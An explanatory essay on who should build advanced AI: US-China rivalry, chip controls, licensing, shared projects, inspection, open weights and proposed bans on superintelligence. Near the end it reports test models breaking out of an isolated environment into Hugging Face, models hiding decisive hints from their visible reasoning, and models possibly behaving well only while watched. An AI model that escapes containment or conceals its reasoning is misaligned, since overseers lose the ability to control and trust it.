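Some of China's best-known computer scientists share Tegmark's worry about control. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, met Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in Beijing. They agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The red lines limit what a system may do, whichever country builds it. Yao and Zhang later signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Other Chinese researchers want to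 go faster. Liang said in the same 2024 interview that China could not remain a follower in AI for ever. Scientists in China can warn about the technology in general, but publicly calling their own government unfit to build it would be a considerable risk, so their silence on that point is little evidence of what they think.

There is little evidence about whom ordinary Chinese people trust to build AI. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, found in 2025 that 72% of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But that question was about the technology, and someone may trust AI without having thought about whether Baidu, the army or a university should build it. Zhang and Dafoe intended to put their questions to Chinese respondents, but nobody seems to have published a Chinese survey that compares builders as theirs did. Such a survey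 would be hard to interpret, because people may not want to tell a stranger that they distrust the state.

### The countries in between

Many governments depend on American or Chinese AI and would rather not depend on either. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", hyperscalers being the giant cloud companies. Such countries had another reason to worry in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models and customers in allied countries lost access along with everybody else. A European hospital or bank that relies on an American model could therefore lose it because of a Commerce Department decision.

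Middle powers do not always side with Washington on the rules either. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including France, India, Canada and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Signing required nothing of the other signatories and did not imply that they trusted China as a builder, but they were evidently willing to discuss AI with Beijing on equal terms.

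The United States has sorted countries by how far it trusts them with chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, blocked sales to China and Russia, and limited sales to most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and Poland. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains the replacement, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Chip designers based in Israel cannot gain the "authorized" status that would exempt their manufacturers from needing a licence.

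For the first five countries, the rule exempts certain buyers connected to the United States. An American cloud company may therefore be able to fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need for a neighbouring one. Officials designed the rule to stop chips and computing power from reaching China, and were probably not concerned with Malaysia's own ambitions. But a country that wanted to build advanced AI independently of the United States and China would now need permission from the United States.

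### Does the public accept the race argument?

Zhang and Dafoe tested the argument on Americans in June 2018. They told respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read a short news article. One quoted an official of the National Security Council and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

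Zhang and Dafoe then asked everyone whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. Respondents put the chance that the two countries could cooperate at 48% for making AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

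The article about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect on either answer. The article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, although Zhang and Dafoe also describe the change as slight. Average agreement was low to begin with, so a small drop in the score can be a large percentage of it. Hawking's article carried much the same warning and had no detectable effect. Three articles and two statements gave six chances for an effect to appear by luck, so the result for Musk's article needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The lack of effect from the China article is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every respondent had already read that an arms race was under way.

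Five years later the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours tighter regulation, commissioned a poll on the same theme. YouGov interviewed 1,118 Americans in early September 2023. According to Vox, the poll presented five versions of the argument that it is better for "us" to have powerful AI than for China to have it, and most respondents rejected each one. In the only version with published figures, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

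The same sponsor, which wants regulation, wrote all five questions and could have chosen favourable wording. The published example mentions only a risk of falling behind, not what would follow if China won. Still, a majority of 67% to 14% is too large to put down to wording alone. Americans who want to restrict AI may also want their country to lead in it, since they can prefer an American builder to a Chinese one without wanting either to go as fast as possible. That would explain why most of RAND's respondents in spring 2025 rated American leadership as important. Unlike the people surveyed in 2018 and 2023, they had heard of DeepSeek. A few months later, Fathom's respondents still leaned towards international coordination over full American control. Neither result suggests that DeepSeek persuaded most of the public to support an all-out race.

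### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks on national security grounds, because they could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Someone who considers China an unacceptable builder could still accept that argument. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

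On 25 September, after Xi's visit to the White House, the American and Chinese governments announced a standing dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, but they could not agree on the dialogue's name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the American term.

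Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the only specific example, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This principle extends the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

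Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as reporting that Xi, at the same meeting, urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. None of the commitments limits what either country may train. By comparing how they test models before release, the two governments also assume that both will keep releasing them, so the dialogue accepts China as a builder in practice without approving of it.

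### Chips

Meanwhile, American policy on chips was changing in the opposite direction. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Chinese government then held up large imports because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips ended up in storage in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

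The November rule also closed a loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that provides large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

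Congress wants to go further and make the limits harder for a president to relax. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that leaders of both parties had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress had yet to pass. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing chip-making machines in China.

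Opinion in Congress had quickly hardened against China's access to chips after a scandal at Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation that Beijing calls groundless. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. The scandal revealed nothing new about how safely Chinese laboratories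 work.

The chip controls depend on where a company is headquartered, not on how careful it is about safety. They also don't treat China as a country that must never build advanced AI. In a November interview, Trump suggested that he might let China buy Blackwell chips after newer ones had overtaken them, perhaps two or three years later, according to HeadTopics. Under that policy, China could build advanced AI, but only some distance behind the United States.

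The policy works only while China needs American chips. Huang and other critics of the controls argue that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei, the Chinese maker of the main alternative, a protected market in which to improve. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States will lose its main way to control how far behind China stays.

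## Could the right to build be limited to a few, or to one shared body?

American chip controls already limit who can build advanced AI, but Washington sets them alone and can change them at any time. Other proposals would limit builders by law or treaty. A closed list would allow only certain builders to proceed. A joint project would move the work into one body that several states own. An inspectorate would let many builders continue and send officials to check them.

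| Design | A proposal for AI | Who could not build | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | A government licence to train advanced models | Developers without a licence | The Non-Proliferation Treaty; the two smallpox laboratories |
| Joint project | A "CERN for AI" | Everyone outside it, but only if the members also ban rival projects | The Baruch Plan of 1946 |
| Inspectorate | The agency OpenAI called for in 2023 | Developers that refuse or fail inspection | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

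### A licence to build

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Congress did not create one. The closest current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced in September 2026. Much of the bill concerns systems short of superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the government's permission to develop or distribute such models and a further approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

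The bill names no companies, but it would exclude any developer that refused to give the department complete access to its data centres and networks. It would probably also exclude foreign developers whose models Americans now download freely, since distribution would need permission too. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the bill gained support after Democrats won the November elections, though moderates in the party may not back it. It remains in committee.

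Licensing creates a list of permitted developers that newcomers can join if they meet the conditions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as models. Before starting work, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system will be acceptably safe. According to the article, such a scheme would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because a developer refused a licence would have procedures for contesting the decision.

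Officials also need a way to stop a company that trains without permission. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would not perform a very large training run without a cryptographic licence, which an authority would grant after an audit. The licence would have to expire, because the owner of the chips controls what information reaches them and could block an order to stop, but could not forge a renewal.

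Most licensing proposals apply only above a threshold, usually the number of calculations used in training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set it at 10²⁶. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ and thinks a training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, 2,000 times the threshold. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, the scheme would eventually cover many ordinary models. If officials raised it, developers could freely build systems that had once seemed dangerous enough to license. Sanders and Casar would let the head of the new department define "advanced" and adjust the definition over time, which is sensible but would also let that official decide who needs permission.

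For now, a licence would shut out few organisations that could otherwise build advanced AI. Because training is so expensive, Belfield expects international rules to concern only five to ten companies. Licensing would exclude more people than the expense does only if training became much cheaper.

### The five nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Governments began signing it in 1968 and it took effect in 1970. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their civil nuclear plants. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, promises them help with it, and obliges the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith towards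 disarmament.

Nearly every country eventually joined, though France and China waited until 1992. India refused because it thought the treaty unfairly allowed only some countries to have the bomb. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s.

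The treaty was only partly responsible for this. Japan and West Germany could have built a bomb, but they had less need of one because the United States protected them. Many other members gave up little by abstaining because they had no realistic prospect of building a weapon, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours were abstaining too. The list also looked provisional. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years and referred to disarmament, so a government could sign it without conceding that five countries should have the bomb permanently. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The five still have their weapons, and other members complain about this whenever they meet to review the treaty.

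### Two laboratories for smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, three years after the last natural case. It had already begun asking the dozens of laboratories that kept samples of the virus to destroy their stocks or hand them over. The request became more persuasive after an accident in 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in a building where researchers worked with the virus, and died. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Siberia. The WHO inspects both sites, and one of its committees has to approve any research with the live virus.

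The other laboratories lost little by giving up the virus. Smallpox had stopped infecting people, nobody made money from the samples, and countries could still protect themselves because the vaccine uses a different virus. This list was also meant to be temporary. The WHO's members resolved in 1996 to destroy the last stocks by 1999, but they have since postponed the date several times, with the United States and Russia arguing that scientists still need the virus for research.

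The list has not always worked, however. One of the two approved countries, the Soviet Union, secretly developed smallpox as a weapon. In 2014 American officials found forgotten vials of the virus in a government laboratory near Washington. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. A list of who may keep samples offers much less protection once a skilled team can make the virus without a sample.

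### What a list of AI builders would have to offer

Countries left off both lists lost little by abstaining, and they could still have reactors or vaccines. Countries left off an AI list would be giving up more. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that AI is already a major economic technology in use around the world, whereas in the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth. They also argue that more nuclear weapons gain a country little once it can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which AI stops adding to a country's power. If that's right, countries on the list would pull further ahead every year, and the others would have good reason to regret signing.

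Belfield suggests rewarding countries that abstain with access to chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, which he models on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. Unlike the treaty, the agreement would not specify which countries may build. Chips are unusually easy to control because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A government that refused certification would have few other suppliers.

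Access to other people's models could be another reward, but it is harder to guarantee. Nuclear treaties depend on a distinction between power stations and bombs, even though a plant that enriches uranium can serve either. The distinction is harder to draw in AI, where the same model can both repair software and break into it. A country that accepted access instead of building its own models would also depend on the builder's government, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

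A cut-off date might also do harm if it made laboratories hurry to qualify. The nuclear treaty avoided this by choosing a date that had already passed. But if diplomats spent three years negotiating a list of laboratories that had reached some level of capability, every laboratory just below that level would have three years to reach it.

### One shared project

The original CERN belongs to about 25 states, which contribute in proportion to their national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to make its results public. The convention doesn't stop others from building particle accelerators, and for decades an American laboratory ran a more powerful one. By itself, a CERN for AI would therefore add a builder rather than limit the number of them.

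A shared body would limit who can build only if its members also forbade other projects. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Belfield's version would start smaller, as a pilot partnership between the American government, its allies and their companies. It would gradually absorb other projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries, so China would be outside while the project gained its lead. Belfield thinks such a body would be more legitimate than a project run by a technology company or a single state, and less likely to provoke a rival. But China might see little difference between an American project and one that includes America's allies.

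In 1946 the United Nations considered a single owner for the most dangerous parts of atomic energy. Stalin had agreed the previous December to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the American State Department asked a group of experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for a proposal. They concluded that inspections would not be enough. Their Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and do all the work that could lead to weapons, while countries could still run power stations. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first bombs, the report relied on transparency and cooperation more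 than on immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. He left mining and refining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the delegates on 14 June that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

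The plan was well received at first. An American telegram signed by Smith (1946) reported that other delegations had announced their governments' approval, and Time found the mainstream American press almost uniformly favourable, though delegates privately called the ban on vetoes "unrealistic". Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

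Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet side also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American bomb. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Both countries went on building, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

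Baruch made things worse by focusing on the veto, which mattered little. As Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out, if a country broke the treaty the others could do as they liked, including go to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough, because any scheme had to proceed in stages, and whoever moved first took the greater risk. Under Baruch's sequence the Soviet Union would have given up its secrets first, and under Gromyko's the United States would have given up its weapons first.

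A shared AI project that included China would have the same problem. The American government would want to know where all of China's advanced chips were before it handed over any models. The Chinese government would want the models first, because once it had disclosed its data centres, the United States could walk away and aim its export controls more precisely. The comparison with 1946 is only one case, and some conditions are better now. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had fewer directly opposed interests. However, the American government owned everything it was offering in 1946, while today it would first have to obtain the models from companies, whose shareholders would expect payment.

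Other writers conclude that partial measures work better. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement, and notes that the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and points to the more modest Soviet–American arms agreements of the 1970s. The partial measures lasted, but the United States and the Soviet Union had built tens of thousands of warheads before those agreements led to real cuts.

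### Inspectors for many builders

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed them. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then adopt them. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The proposal excluded nobody by name, but it would have stopped any developer that refused inspection.

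The IAEA has much less power than this. It can verify that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons and report its findings to the Security Council, but it cannot close a reactor. It also mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear states admit its inspectors only to sites that they volunteer. The AI projects that need inspecting are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect the two countries best able to refuse.

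The experts of 1946 rejected inspection partly because, as The Spectator (1946) explained, "the inspectors would not always know what to look for". The same problem applies to AI. Safety tests are still new, and an inspector can look at a model's parameters without being able to tell what it will do. Counting chips is easier. Belfield describes a scheme in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be running an unreported training job. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the work itself, which should make companies and governments more willing to let them in.

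That works only for data centres the auditors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much weaker if developers learned to train large models with less computing power or to spread the work over many small sites. OpenAI saw the same problem with stopping superintelligence altogether, which it said would require "something like a global surveillance regime". The inspectorate it proposed would need some of the same surveillance to find hidden projects.

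Congress is considering a domestic version, the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers would not need licences themselves, but the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would therefore have to show that a company was dangerous, whereas under Sanders and Casar's bill the company would have to show that it was safe.

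### Do people want international rules?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Everyone judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the features were random, any difference in how often people chose international and national proposals, for example, must come from that feature or from luck.

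The aim of the rules mattered most. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, so safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%. People also slightly preferred government to firms and international to national rules, by about three points each. Averaged over the seven countries, an international proposal won about 51.5% of the time.

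The average also hides the division between countries that matters most for a treaty. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, most clearly in warfare, and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States are home to nearly all the leading builders. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position. Chinese respondents may also simply have taken "international" to mean rules written by Western countries.

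Both of the smaller preferences grew during the survey. The preference for government rules rose by three to four points after the first group of questions, and the preference for international ones was almost three points stronger in the last group than in the first. Since each preference averages only about three points, the one for government rules was probably very small at first. The preference for safety hardly changed. Nearly 40% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same without them.

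Respondents in the experiment were asked who should write the rules, not who should build, so they could want strict international rules for five permitted companies or for a thousand. The experiment also provides little evidence about joint projects, which may be more popular with Americans. In the RAND survey, a multinational partnership was one of the options they chose most often. Well-off, well-educated professionals cared less about safety than other respondents and more about having governments in charge, but were no keener on international rules. Officials who negotiate a treaty are likely to come from that group.

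### Letting anyone build

Some people think no list could be acceptable, because whoever wrote it would be choosing who holds power. Marc Andreessen, an American investor, warned in June 2023 that the heads of AI companies stood to profit from rules that protected a cartel of government-approved suppliers. His firm invests in start-ups, so he had an interest too, but Altman had indeed asked for licences only weeks before. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that publishing models' parameters would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let more people look for faults. Open-weight models also suit countries that would be left off a list, because no foreign government can switch off a copy they have already downloaded.

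But a developer cannot take a model back after publishing it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers of open-weight models usually cannot monitor how people use them. Anyone with modest skill and hardware can also train a model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A company that finds criminals using its own service to break into banks can close their accounts or switch the model off, but it can do neither with a published model. Withdrawing the developer's licence at that point would not help either.

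Defenders of openness reply that everyone can use a published model to find and repair weaknesses, and that most of what criminals would learn from it is available elsewhere. They can add that limiting who may build models doesn't prevent theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the level of security at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing a model. If a foreign intelligence service can steal the parameters anyway, secrecy mainly keeps them from people who wouldn't steal them.

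This is a good argument about theft by states, but a state that steals a model has every reason to keep it to itself, whereas publication gives it to every criminal group at once. The claim that criminals could learn the same things elsewhere was convincing for the open models of 2023, which mostly repeated what people could find in books, but it would be much less convincing for a model that could find unknown software weaknesses by itself. The *Framework* therefore treats openness for the most capable models as a separate question from openness in general, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal drew the same line by leaving open-source projects below the threshold alone. Zuckerberg came closer to this position in 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

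Open weights give people only a limited right to build, because training a model from scratch still costs more than almost anyone can pay. People who want everyone to have advanced AI therefore depend on DeepSeek, Meta or another rich developer to keep paying for training and releasing the weights, and any of those companies can stop.

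## Why do some say nobody should build it, and how far has that view spread?

Unlike supporters of open-weight models or licensing, some people say that nobody is fit to build superintelligence, however careful or well supervised, and that governments should ban everyone from building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which spent much of two decades looking for a way to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky had earlier helped the industry by introducing DeepMind's founders in 2010 to Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

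### Why the builder's character would not matter

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a large model's answers score well. They don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and they cannot read the result as they would ordinary software. They know that the model behaved well in training, but not why. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model made this way will usually end up with aims that its makers did not intend. They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy.

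On this view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would use the world's resources to pursue them, and nobody would be able to stop it. Engineers made aircraft and reactors safer by studying accidents, but this failure would kill everyone who could learn from it. A scrupulous laboratory's good intentions would not help, because its methods would be much the same as a reckless laboratory's. Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to systems built with something like current techniques, and do not say that people could never build superintelligence safely.

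The case for stopping everyone depends on how likely even a careful builder is to fail. Suppose a careful laboratory would have a 95% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a careless one 99%. Choosing the careful laboratory removes 4 percentage points of risk, and stopping it too removes another 95. If the chances were 5% and 25%, choosing the careful laboratory would remove 20 points and stopping it only 5 more. Many people who warn about AI give estimates closer to the second case. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Someone with that estimate can be frightened of AI and still care a great deal about who builds it.

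In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international treaty prohibiting superintelligence, because he sees no technical solution that would keep people in control of it. Three years earlier he had co-written the proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium. He adds that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. This weakens the argument that a careful laboratory should build first because its rivals are careless, since building first would not stop them.

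Some opponents of superintelligence also worry about who would use it. When Representative Casar introduced his bill to ban it, he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A better builder would partly address the fear of the wrong humans.

### Is the premise true?

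In a reply to Miotti published by Persuasion, a veteran of the computer industry argued that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and not a quantity on which machines can overtake people. He said that programs have long written other programs, and that improvement always levels off. He called it preposterous that machines would form their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

The point about measurement is fair and makes a ban hard to draft, but it has little bearing on the danger. A system that could break into most computers and deceive most people would be dangerous whatever anyone called it. Improvement probably levels off somewhere, but the reply gives no reason to expect this near the human level. Its author also says that users can now follow a chatbot's deliberations by clicking on its "thinking" display. This is weak reassurance, because Anthropic's researchers reported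 in 2025 that models often omit from this text the hint that determined their answer.

The evidence on AI systems' goals is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar intrusions. These systems did things their developers had not wanted, but none tried to take over the world. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers can watch how a model behaves and retrain it. They therefore have some chance of correcting bad aims in weaker systems first, though a capable model might behave well only while it is being watched. The objections weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty more than they weaken the claim that the risk is serious.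 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's models, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20% and supports a prohibition.

### Could a ban work, and what would it cost?

Miotti thinks governments could enforce a treaty because building advanced AI takes so much equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Treaty members would respond to a project outside the treaty with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further, requiring international monitoring of anyone with more than about eight of the best chips of 2024,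 and would accept air strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort.

The reply in Persuasion calls such remedies unrealistic. Miotti concedes that there is little appetite for international cooperation in Washington, but answers that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the bomb, while a ban on superintelligence could make no exceptions. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a closer parallel because it applied to everyone, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, so a ban on superintelligence could work better for a time. Miotti expects better algorithms and chips to make monitoring impossible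 eventually, perhaps within a few years. If he's right, a ban could delay superintelligence but could not last without some new way of enforcing it.

The other objection is that not building superintelligence would mean giving up its benefits. The reply to Miotti argues that a system able to design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, or against all such viruses, and that AI might help with climate change or an approaching asteroid. About 60 million people die each year, so anyone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases must see even a ten-year delay as a terrible loss.

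Supporters of a ban answer that doctors and scientists do not need superintelligence. Max Tegmark's "tool AI" would help with specific problems. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" when he backed a prohibition. Specialised systems have already achieved a lot, most famously in predicting the shapes of proteins, but they may never deliver everything people hope for from superintelligence. If governments could later lift the ban, it would only delay the remaining benefits. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premise would expect no benefits to delay, because nobody would survive to enjoy them.

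### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write safety rules that outsiders would audit, and the same laboratories would then resume work. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 1,000 people had signed at publication, many of them researchers and technology executives. The total eventually passed 30,000, but no leading laboratory paused.

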